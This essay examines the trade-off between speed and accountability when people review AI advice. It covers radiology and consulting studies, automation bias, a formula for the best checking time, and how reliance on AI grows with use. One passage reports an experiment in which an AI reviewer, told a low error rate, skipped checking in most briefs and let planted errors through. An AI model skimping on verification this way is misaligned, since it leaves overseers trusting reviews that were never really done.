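# Speed and accountability in AI-assisted decisions, and what happens when the AI's advice is wrong

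## Speed, checking and accountability in AI-assisted decisions

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system supplies an answer, a recommendation or a draft, called AI advice, and a person makes the final decision. This person, the reviewer, can accept, change or reject the advice before it takes effect. Reviewers include radiologists signing reports and claims assessors settling claims. The arrangement appeals to employers largely because it is faster, since the reviewer doesn't have to work out the answer from scratch, and a named person is still accountable for the result. But checking the advice also takes time, and a reviewer who rushes or skips the check can approve mistakes that he or she would not have made alone.

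Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, timed eight radiologists at a hospital in Singapore on 1,054 chest X-rays, first without help and then, after a four-week break, on the same images with AI software. The software checks for ten kinds of finding, such as a nodule or fluid around the lung, and displays each one as a tag with a heat map and a probability. The radiologist agrees or disagrees with each tag. Agreed findings go into a report template, and the radiologist can add others by hand before finalising the report. The median time from opening an image to finalising its report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For normal images it fell to 12 seconds.

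Some of the time saved is clerical work, which is no loss, but some may be time spent thinking. Sridharan and colleagues suggest that radiologists have a lower threshold for finalising a report when the software also finds the image normal. Their timings cannot separate clerical savings from reduced thinking, and they did not measure diagnostic accuracy. The radiologists removed at least one suggested finding in 46.7% of cases, so they did not simply accept the software's output, but they added a finding it had not flagged in only 3.1%. Neither figure shows whether the removals were correct, or how many findings both the software and the radiologist missed.

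Checking here means the time and effort a reviewer spends finding out whether the advice is right, as opposed to reading it. Twelve seconds may be enough for a radiologist with 15 years' experience, the average in this group, to check advice on a plainly normal image. Confirming this would require an unaided baseline, meaning how accurate and how fast the same kind of person is without AI advice. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use a similar baseline to design tests of AI use, defining a serious failure by comparison with a competent person working without AI. They note that people with AI do better on average than people alone, but that someone who relies on AI for work beyond its abilities can do worse than with no help.

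### Whose name, and whose judgement

The radiologist remained responsible for the X-ray report after the software arrived. Official guidance is consistent with this. In *Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How* (2026), the minister says that Singapore's updated guidelines on AI in healthcare keep professional judgement with people. Patient Safety Learning reports that the UK's General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI.

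Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A radiologist's forum might be a regulator or a court, and a claims assessor's might be an internal auditor. Both are accountable for their decisions however quickly they reviewed the case.

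The person formally accountable for a decision may therefore lack the practical ability to judge it, which depends on time, skill and access to evidence other than the AI's advice. The social psychologist Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, criticises public policy for focusing mostly on formal accountability, such as whether an agency disclosed its system and whether a human can technically intervene. An agency can meet both conditions even if the official responsible has no realistic chance of spotting an error. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that a clinician can meet a "human in the loop" requirement by countersigning a recommendation without examining it.

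People who check an AI's advice also need to be able to reject it, which can be difficult even when they have reached their own view. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to needless and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and justifying the decision to forgo a biopsy, and it risks harming the patient if the tool turns out to be right.

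Transparency is the usual proposal for closing the gap. It means accompanying the advice with information about its reasons, sources or likely reliability, such as the heat maps and probabilities on the Singapore X-rays. In principle this makes checking quicker, because the reviewer knows where to look and when to be suspicious. It can also make a wrong answer look more convincing, so its value depends on how reviewers use it.

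### Four outcomes, and what an average conceals

Advice is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | The reviewer benefits from good advice | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | The reviewer catches the error |

Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives these standard definitions. Overreliance results in an escaped error, which is a mistake in the advice that passes review and reaches the final decision.

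An invented example shows why the four should be kept separate. An insurer's assessors must decide whether to pay each of 100 claims. The AI's advice is right on 90 claims and wrong on 10. The first column below gives the baseline, where assessors decide the same claims without the advice. The other two columns describe assessors who see the advice and use it in different ways.

| | Unaided | Quick reviewer | Careful reviewer |
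|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per claim | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Correct decisions on the 90 claims with right advice | 77 | 88 | 83 |
| Correct decisions on the 10 claims with wrong advice | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Correct decisions in all | 85 | 91 | 91 |

A manager who sees only total accuracy and time will prefer the quick reviewer, who is as accurate as the careful one in little more than half the time and beats the unaided baseline on both measures. Yet on the ten claims where the AI's advice is wrong, the quick reviewer gets three right, while an unaided assessor would get eight. The quick reviewer still has the higher total because they get eleven more of the other claims right. Both reviewers make nine mistakes, but the quick one accepts wrong advice seven times and rejects good advice twice, while the careful one accepts wrong advice twice and rejects good advice seven times. If the AI tends to fail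 on large or unusual claims, the quick reviewer's seven missed errors could cost more than all the other mistakes together.

The average is also fragile. For a yes-or-no decision, the reviewer's accuracy is

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

where p is the share of advice that is right, a is the share of right advice that the reviewer accepts, and r is the share of wrong advice that the reviewer rejects. The quick reviewer has a high a (88 out of 90) and a low r (3 out of 10). Suppose the insurer moves into a new line of business, where unaided assessors still get 85 claims in 100 right but the advice is right only 80% of the time. If neither reviewer changes habits, the careful one still gets about 90 right. The quick one gets about 84, which is worse than having no AI at all, and nothing in the earlier total of 91 gave warning of it.

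Researchers have been slow to act on this. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance, even though the review had already excluded studies with no measure of appropriate reliance. Counting how often people agree with the AI is not a substitute for these measures. In the example, the quick reviewer agrees with the AI on 95 claims and the careful one on 85, but we can't tell from those counts who was right to agree.

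The four outcomes don't show what the reviewer would have decided alone. An unaided assessor gets two of the ten difficult claims wrong, so the advice may not explain all seven errors the quick reviewer let through, though it must explain at least five. Experimenters therefore ask participants for an answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise their answer; 20 of the 22 experiments included this step. This isolates the effect of the advice, but it also makes people do work that AI advice normally spares them, so they may be more careful than they would be at a desk with the advice already on the screen.

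### Automation bias

Concern about people deferring to machines predates current AI systems. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied pilots and students using automated aids and called what they found automation bias. The term now means the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attributed the bias to people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively seeking and weighing information.

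A commission error is following a machine's wrong prompt without verifying it, or despite other evidence. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine gave no prompt. In *Automation*, Skitka measured both with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to events. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges were fully reliable.

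On average they did better than the students without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. At the six silent events, though, they missed 2.44, while the unaided group missed 0.18. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, with accurate gauges in front of them. The arithmetic resembles the insurance example. On the 88 events with correct prompts the aid was worth about 11 extra correct responses, and on the other 12 it cost about 6. (The unaided group had no false instructions to resist, so the silent events make the fairer comparison.)

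Omission errors may be harder to prevent than commission errors. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that explaining both kinds of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors. Adding a second crew member reduced neither. A reviewer can check a wrong prompt, but the only way to catch a missing one is to go over the whole case as if the machine were not there, which uses up the time it was supposed to save.

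Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable as part of the experiment had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the fact, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to check and to feel responsible. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that assigning responsibility is enough to make people check. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, concluded that experience is not a reliable remedy either. Complacency, a related lapse in monitoring that occurs when several tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

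The same two errors appear with AI advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. The researchers had packed the test set with AI errors, so the results are evidence that readers can be misled, but little evidence of how often this does harm in a clinic. The problem may not be specific to AI, since Sánchez also reports an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert.

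### A trade-off that may or may not exist

Spatola (2024) named the conflict between speed and accountability in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, a study of how different chatbot formats affect performance and over-reliance. In some settings, nobody has found the loss that "trade-off" implies. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed radiologists who edited AI drafts in live care. Mean documentation time fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Colleagues reviewed 400 reports written with drafts and 400 written without, not knowing which were which, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. That result averages over good and bad drafts, so it could hide errors caused by the bad ones. A Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, summarised by Sánchez, provides stronger evidence. AI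 support cut the reading workload by 44% and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, which would include those the screening had missed, were no more common.

Whether speed conflicts with accountability is therefore an empirical question, to be tested separately for each kind of work. Researchers would need to measure how much of the time reviewers save by using AI advice would have gone to checks that catch wrong advice. They would also need to compare the decisions reviewers make when the advice is wrong with the decisions they make on the same cases without AI.

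## How much checking is worth its time

A reviewer who checks every AI draft in full uses up much of the time the AI saved, while one who never checks passes on every mistake. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a formula for the amount of checking that minimizes overall loss. It builds on search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s to plan searches at sea. An error in a draft is like one of Koopman's targets because it may not be there, and a person who has looked for a while without finding one can't be certain there is none.

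### The model

Lijo's model has four quantities, and it counts all costs in minutes.

- q is the error rate, the share of AI drafts that contain an error.
- κ (kappa) is the average time a reviewer needs to find an error when there is one.
- R is the repair cost, the time it takes to fix an error the reviewer has found.
- c is the cost of an escaped error, the time someone later spends dealing with it. It is larger than R and often falls on somebody other than the reviewer.

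If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes of checking is

chance of finding the error = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in the first five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. In each further five minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of the remaining errors, and so fewer errors than in the previous five.

Checking is worth continuing as long as the next minute saves more than a minute. After V minutes, the chance that the draft still holds an unfound error is q × exp(−V/κ). One more minute finds such an error with a probability of roughly 1/κ, and finding it saves c − R, because somebody repairs the error now instead of dealing with it later. The reviewer should therefore stop when

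q × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ = 1

At that point the chance of an unfound error has fallen to a threshold, q\*, and solving for V gives the best checking time:

q\* = κ/(c − R)

best checking time = κ ln(q/q\*)

If the error rate is below q\* to begin with, the best checking time is zero.

Suppose κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so an escaped error takes ten hours to undo. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%.

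| Error rate of the drafts | Best checking time (minutes) | Escaped errors per 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column shows that as long as checking is worth its time, the reviewer stops at the same level of remaining risk, however good the first drafts were. A better AI gets the reviewer to that level sooner, so the work is faster but no more accurate. Accuracy improves only when the AI's error rate falls below q\* and the reviewer stops checking altogether.

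A drop in checking time isn't in itself a sign of carelessness. Cutting it from 12 minutes to less than one is the right response when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%. The Singapore radiologists who finalised reports on normal X-rays in 12 seconds may have adjusted in this way, or they may have checked too little.

Under the formula, each tenfold fall in the error rate cuts the best checking time by about 2.3κ, until the error rate reaches the threshold. Making errors easier to find helps more. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the best checking time for drafts with a 10% error rate drops from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, the threshold halves to 0.42%, and half as many errors escape. Gérard Cachon, a professor at the Wharton School, argues informally in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that makes inspection faster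 or easier will improve outcomes. Explanations and source links are meant to do this, though they don't always succeed.

### Trusting the AI too much

So far the reviewer has known how often the AI is wrong. Suppose instead that 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes only 1% do. The reviewer then stops checking after less than a minute, and 8.5 errors escape per 100 drafts instead of 0.85.

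| Average minutes per draft | Reviewer believes 10%, correctly | Reviewer believes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 12.3 | 0.8 |
| Repairing errors found | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Dealing with escaped errors later | 5.1 | 50.8 |
| Total | 18.3 | 51.8 |

By the clock, the overtrusting reviewer is about 12 minutes faster on each draft. Once the later costs come in, the same reviewer is 33.5 minutes slower. For a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, but still checks at least a little, the loss per draft is

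loss = κ(m − 1 − ln m)

Trusting the AI too little does less harm than trusting it too much. A reviewer who believed that every draft was wrong, when 10% were, would spend 11.5 minutes too long on each check but would also catch a few more errors, for a net loss of 7 minutes. An employer who measures only the time spent checking would still prefer the reviewer who trusts too much.

Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had a tool for looking up one line of a company's accounts at a time. The drafts were short briefs with nine financial figures about three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. The prompt set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours per escaped error, and it also gave an error rate for the drafts. When the prompt gave the true rate of 30%, no errors escaped in 40 briefs. When it gave 3%, errors escaped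 in 22.5% of the briefs, and the AI looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews.

The extra errors got through entirely because the AI checked less. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Warning the AI to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. The results did differ from the formula in one respect. The formula would have the amount of checking rise gradually, but when the prompt gave the true error rate, the AI checked either all nine figures or none in 96% of reviews.

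This experiment tested an AI, not people. The AI had the costs written into its prompt and did the arithmetic, whereas a human assessor has at best a rough idea of the stakes. The evidence on people is mixed. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment in which the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed the recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert. The formula also recommends checking a better AI less, but blind acceptance is right only below the threshold.

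In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants judged whether statements were true or false after they saw an AI's estimate of the probability. A confident estimate reduced their effort, but this only slightly affected the quality of their own judgement. The larger problem was that they gave the AI too little weight. When it was confident, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. The researchers attributed this to overconfidence in their own judgement rather than distrust of the AI. So a reviewer may check less and still give the advice too little weight.

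### The price of an escaped error

The model needs a value for c, and there is no general one. A wrong figure in a board paper may cost days, and a wrong colour on a slide almost nothing. Lijo's solution is to report the cost at which a tool stops being worthwhile:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it saves 18/0.03, or 600 minutes, for each extra error. Anyone who loses less than ten hours to an error therefore gains from using it. The calculation requires only timings with and without AI, and an audit of the finished work from both by someone who doesn't know which tasks used AI. It doesn't depend on the search formula.

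An experiment with management consultants shows how low this figure can be. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) recruited 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group and gave 373 of them a business case in which they had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet appeared to contain everything they needed, but the interview notes held details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the task so that the April 2023 version of GPT-4 would get it wrong without considerable human guidance. A control group worked without AI, a second group had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write good prompts.

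| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time (minutes) | 37.7 | 30.9 | 26.2 |
| Coherence, as rated by graders (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Break-even cost of an error (minutes) | | 49 | 47 |

With GPT-4 and the overview, consultants saved 11.5 minutes and gave wrong answers 24.5 percentage points more often. The AI was therefore worth using on this task only if someone could catch and undo a wrong recommendation in less than about 47 minutes (11.5 divided by 0.245), which is not much longer than the 37.7 minutes it took to do the whole task by hand. Catching and undoing wrong advice to a chief executive about which brand to back would probably take longer.

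The graders, who did not know the right answer, rated wrong recommendations as more coherent when they were written with AI than those written without AI. A partner who reads such a recommendation before it goes to the client may therefore find the mistake harder to spot.

The published data can't show whether the result came from overtrust or low stakes. Overtrust would fit the finding that consultants with the prompting overview, who might have felt more confident in the tool, were both the fastest and the least accurate. Low stakes would produce the same pattern. Performance could affect the consultants' bonuses, but no real client would suffer from a wrong answer, and under Lijo's formula, a reviewer with a low c should check very little.

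In the other half of the experiment, 385 consultants developed a new shoe for a niche market, working through 18 tasks that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 could do them well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers about a third higher than the control group's. When a tool makes work faster and at least as accurate, there is no need to weigh the time saved against extra errors. There is also no tradeoff when it makes work slower and no more accurate, as METR, an AI evaluation group, may have found with experienced software developers.

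The break-even cost is calculated from averages and, like them, treats all errors alike. In the earlier insurance example, the quick reviewer saves three minutes a claim and makes no more mistakes than the careful one, so quick review seems worthwhile however serious a mistake would be. In the new line of business, where the AI is wrong more often, the quick reviewer makes between five and six more mistakes per 100 claims than the careful one, and the break-even cost drops to 54 minutes. A break-even cost from one kind of case therefore shouldn't be applied to another.

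### Why review time limits the speedup

A reviewer has to read and check even good drafts, which limits how much time AI can save. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience design tasks based on their own jobs. On 220 of these tasks, an expert working alone took 404 minutes on average, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes.

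Experts also needed 109 minutes on average to assess a draft, and they rated GPT-5's work better than a human expert's only 39% of the time. If an expert asks for one draft, assesses it, and does the task by hand when the draft isn't good enough, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. That makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as without AI, or 1.39 times as fast if the expert can keep asking for new drafts. With the older GPT-4o, whose drafts were rated better only 12.5% of the time, trying one draft first would have made the expert slower.

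Assuming that every inferior draft needs a complete redo is harsh, since many need only a small correction. Lijo therefore calculated the speedup at the other extreme, where repairs take no time, as 404/(4.5 + 109), or about 3.6. Today's AI systems write better drafts than GPT-5 did, but only faster review, or skipping review, can raise this limit.

The 109-minute figure is rough. It comes from graders seeing a task for the first time and comparing several pieces of work, so a practised reviewer might be quicker. But the calculation assumes that the review catches every bad draft, and Patwardhan and colleagues did not account for catastrophic mistakes. They had other experts look at GPT-5's losing drafts, and the experts classed about 3% as catastrophic if used, for example because the draft gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

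The ceiling is a version of Amdahl's law in computing, which holds that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speedup of the whole. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies it to longer projects. Liang divides the human effort into specifying what is wanted, checking the output, correcting errors and breaking the work into pieces, and assumes that each grows with the size of the task. A better AI reduces the effort per decision, but twice the work still takes twice the effort. Liang calls this result bookkeeping because it follows directly from the assumptions. The assumption about checking fails where a machine can do the checking, as with software that has good tests or mathematics with formal proofs, though a person must still specify what the software should do.

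How much time AI can save depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work. Ahuja (2026) argues in *The Checking Problem* that a tool for copying fixed details out of financial documents can be worth using even if a person checks every item, because looking up a fee is much quicker than compiling the whole table. When checking a judgement takes nearly as long as making it, reviewing every one removes most of the benefit.

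### Checking some drafts more than others

Reviewers can spend more time on the drafts that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong on 2% of routine insurance claims and 20% of unusual ones, and one claim in ten is unusual. The average error rate is 3.8%. With the same costs as before, a reviewer who knows only this average should spend 7.5 minutes on every claim. A reviewer who can tell the two kinds apart should spend 4.3 minutes on routine claims and 15.8 on unusual ones, an average of 5.4. Both let through 0.85 errors per 100 claims, but the second spends about two minutes less per claim. The second also misses errors in only 0.85% of unusual claims, compared with 4.5% for the first.

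Checking only the risky drafts works only if something marks them. Ahuja ran six kinds of financial-document work through four AI models and calculated how much of the output a person would have to inspect to leave errors in at most 1% of items. When the AI gave no indication of its confidence, the person would have to inspect all of it. When the AI had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 combinations of model and task. No human reviewers took part, so these figures apply to a perfect reviewer.

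Agarwal and colleagues tested rules that let the AI decide some cases alone. The best rule for their fact-checking task left confident cases to the AI and sent uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's estimate on those uncertain cases added almost nothing. The researchers then estimated the results if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced the GPT-4o used in the original experiment. The best rule still sent some cases to people, but it was only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. On a task like this one, the AI's error rate may already be so low that human checking adds very little.

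### When checking can stop

By Lijo's formula, a reviewer should stop checking once the AI's error rate is below q\*, but someone has to check many drafts to establish that it is. If the error rate were exactly at the threshold of 0.85%, the chance of finding no error in 352 consecutive drafts would be 5%. A reviewer who finds no error in that many drafts can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than the threshold. In general, about 3/q\* clean drafts are needed. If an escaped error wastes 100 hours instead of 10, the threshold falls to 0.08% and the number of clean drafts needed rises to about 3,600.

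The drafts used to count the AI's errors must be of the same kind as those the reviewer wants to stop checking, and a high score on a public benchmark can't replace that count. A new version of the AI may have a different error rate, so it arguably needs a new count. Once reviewers stop checking, they also stop learning how often the AI is wrong. Continuing to audit a random sample would avoid this and take a fraction of the time needed to check every draft.

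Sometimes the error count is low enough to justify stopping the checks. In another part of Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, wrote 140 briefs with no errors of its own, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. The prompt set the time for a full check at 27 minutes and the time lost to an escaped error at 600 minutes, so checking saved time only if the error rate was above 4.5%. About 67 clean briefs would have been enough to rule out a rate that high. On 20 sets of company accounts, Lijo compared the smaller model plus a reviewer with the larger model working alone. Neither let an error through, but the arrangement with a reviewer took 3.2 times as long and cost 2.2 times as much.

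### Assumptions that may fail

The formulas depend on how the chance of finding an error grows with checking time. When Lijo tried two other patterns, the rule for the best checking time no longer held, and escaped errors no longer stayed at a fixed level. But the finding about overtrust holds whatever the pattern. A reviewer who underestimates the error rate never checks for longer, and never lets fewer errors through, than one who knows the true rate.

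The model also treats κ as fixed, which means that an error is as easy to find when errors are one in a thousand as when they are one in ten. This doesn't seem to be true of people. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data missed a larger share of the items they were looking for when those items were rare, as earlier research on visual search had also found. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the target items when these made up 10% of the total. If the same is true of AI errors, κ rises as the AI improves. The threshold then rises too, and a better AI could lead to more escaped errors for as long as checking continues.

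Another simplification is that the reviewer never rejects correct advice. In practice, a suspicious reviewer sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, so underreliance reduces accuracy as well as taking time. Lijo's conclusion that too much suspicion does less harm than too much trust doesn't account for these errors.

The model's most important assumption for accountability is that the reviewer counts all the time the firm loses to an escaped error. Suppose the firm loses 600 minutes but the reviewer counts only 60 of them. The reviewer's threshold is then 5/50, or 10%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer does best by not checking, and the firm loses an average of 60 minutes per draft to escaped errors, even though the reviewer knows the exact error rate. In theory, making reviewers answerable for mistakes should lead them to count more of the firm's loss. However, Mosier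 and colleagues' pilots did not perform significantly better when the researchers made them accountable.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict of interest. A worker decides whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and how much effort to put into verifying the result. The worker gains from a correct result, loses from a wrong one and bears the burden of the effort. The employer has more at stake in the result and bears only part of that burden. The model's worker does best by delegating either always or never, and so works by hand, uses AI and checks the result, or uses AI without checking. A tiny difference in skill can move a worker from one of these to another, so checking may stop suddenly. The switch becomes more gradual if the model includes a drawback that grows with the amount of delegation.

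Two of the results are counterintuitive. Workers who get slightly better at spotting errors may start to delegate before they are good enough at it, which leaves the employer worse off. A more capable AI can also leave the employer worse off when workers are poor at spotting errors, because they are more tempted to hand over work they can't verify. Overestimating the AI makes both problems worse, but both can occur without it.

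Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi illustrate the model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the expert labels completely in 44.7% of cases and took 172.5 seconds per case. With AI, the clinician matched them in 39.5% of cases and took 116.8 seconds. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. According to the model, the clinician spent most of the assisted time verifying and caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The break-even point is about 18 minutes saved per additional error, but the drop in accuracy is only two cases, far too few to draw conclusions about this clinician, let alone others.

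Paying reviewers for visible checking reduces the harm in the model, but it may become more expensive as AI improves. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer, because checking so seldom finds one. A firm may then reasonably choose to rely on the AI alone and accept an occasional failure, or even to buy a less reliable AI that keeps its staff attentive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that competition will push firms towards relying on the AI alone, since the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of verifying it.

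## How quick answers build reliance over repeated use

The formulas for checking treat each draft separately, but a claims assessor with an AI tool sees hundreds of drafts, and each one can affect how the assessor treats the next. A run of right answers gives the assessor a reason to check less. This saves time and nothing goes wrong, so it becomes a habit. The assessor also gets less practice at working out claims unaided, the skill needed to spot a bad answer. When the AI eventually gives a wrong answer, the assessor approves it.

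Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately. Spatola's 2024 study of the efficiency-accountability trade-off, which comes closest to testing the whole sequence, compared three formats of chatbot help: instructions for doing the task, the answer alone, or both. According to Spatola's later account, formats built for immediate efficiency, especially those that supplied direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. People who had come to rely on the chatbot were then less able to detect even obvious errors in its guidance. The account doesn't give the size of these effects or establish whether instructions alone improved people's work or merely did less harm than answers.

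A comparison of chatbot formats can't show how long such reliance lasts at work, where people know their subject, use a tool for months and answer for the result. People may have missed the errors because they stopped looking for them or because they became worse at recognising them. Reviewers who have stopped looking need a reason to start again, while those who have lost the skill need practice. Sánchez describes an experiment without chatbots that also used correct advice to build trust before introducing mistakes, showing radiologists ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones.

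### Why one use leads to another

People turn to AI partly because they expect it to save time, but on small tasks they greatly overestimate how much. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants on tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or summarising a short passage. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, while others did them, either alone or with a GPT-4o chatbot. The predicted saving was 55.7 seconds per task, but the actual saving was 7.5 seconds, too little to rule out chance. On the easier versions, people with the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than people without it.

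Participants predicted their unaided times well, but took twice as long with AI as they expected. They spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing the prompt and 37.6 seconds dealing with the reply, so a faster model would change little. A manager who used the predicted time saving in the break-even formula would overstate the tolerable cost of an error more than sevenfold.

In another study, Yu and colleagues had people complete two tasks either alone or with the chatbot, then let them choose how to do two more easy ones. Those who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The people who had started alone used it about as often as a control group that had only filled in a personality questionnaire, so working alone had not put them off AI. People who had used the chatbot were less inclined to agree that the easy tasks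 were quicker to do by hand, so experience with it had not corrected the illusion either.

The researchers measured this carry-over within minutes, and it may just be inertia. They also removed wrong and low-quality answers before comparing times, so the timings don't show whether people checked what the chatbot told them. On larger tasks, AI can actually save time, as it did for the Singapore radiologists, which makes the habit easier to justify.

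### Better advice and less effort

Once people are using AI, its quality may affect how hard they work. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, sets out a model of a recruiter deciding whether to interview a candidate. The AI sends a signal about the candidate, from which the recruiter works out the probability P that the candidate is good. The recruiter can go along with the more likely answer, or make an effort and find out for certain. A right decision is worth 1, and the effort costs C, which is less than ½. Effort is worthwhile only when the signal leaves enough doubt:

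C < P < 1 − C

Suppose C is 0.1. If the AI never makes the recruiter more than 80% sure, the recruiter investigates every candidate and every decision is right. If a better AI makes the recruiter 95% sure each time, the recruiter accepts its view and 5% of decisions are wrong. Accuracy returns to 100% only as the AI approaches perfection. Accepting the advice makes sense for the recruiter, because it saves 0.1 and loses only 0.05 on average, but the employer gets worse decisions than it did with the weaker AI.

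To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software job. The recruiters had to judge only the candidates' math ability. Dell'Acqua knew each candidate's math score because he had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. He told them in the instructions how accurate the AI was, and he paid a bonus of up to $20 for accurate judgments.

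Each recruiter screened four applications unaided and then eight with the help they had been given, learning after each one whether the decision was right. The results below cover only the remaining 32 applications, which came without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
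| Advice followed | | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent over 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point score that also reflected the recruiters' confidence, the group with the 75% AI scored 7.37 and the other group 7.16, a difference just short of conventional significance (p = 0.06). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which describes the time difference better than the accuracy results.

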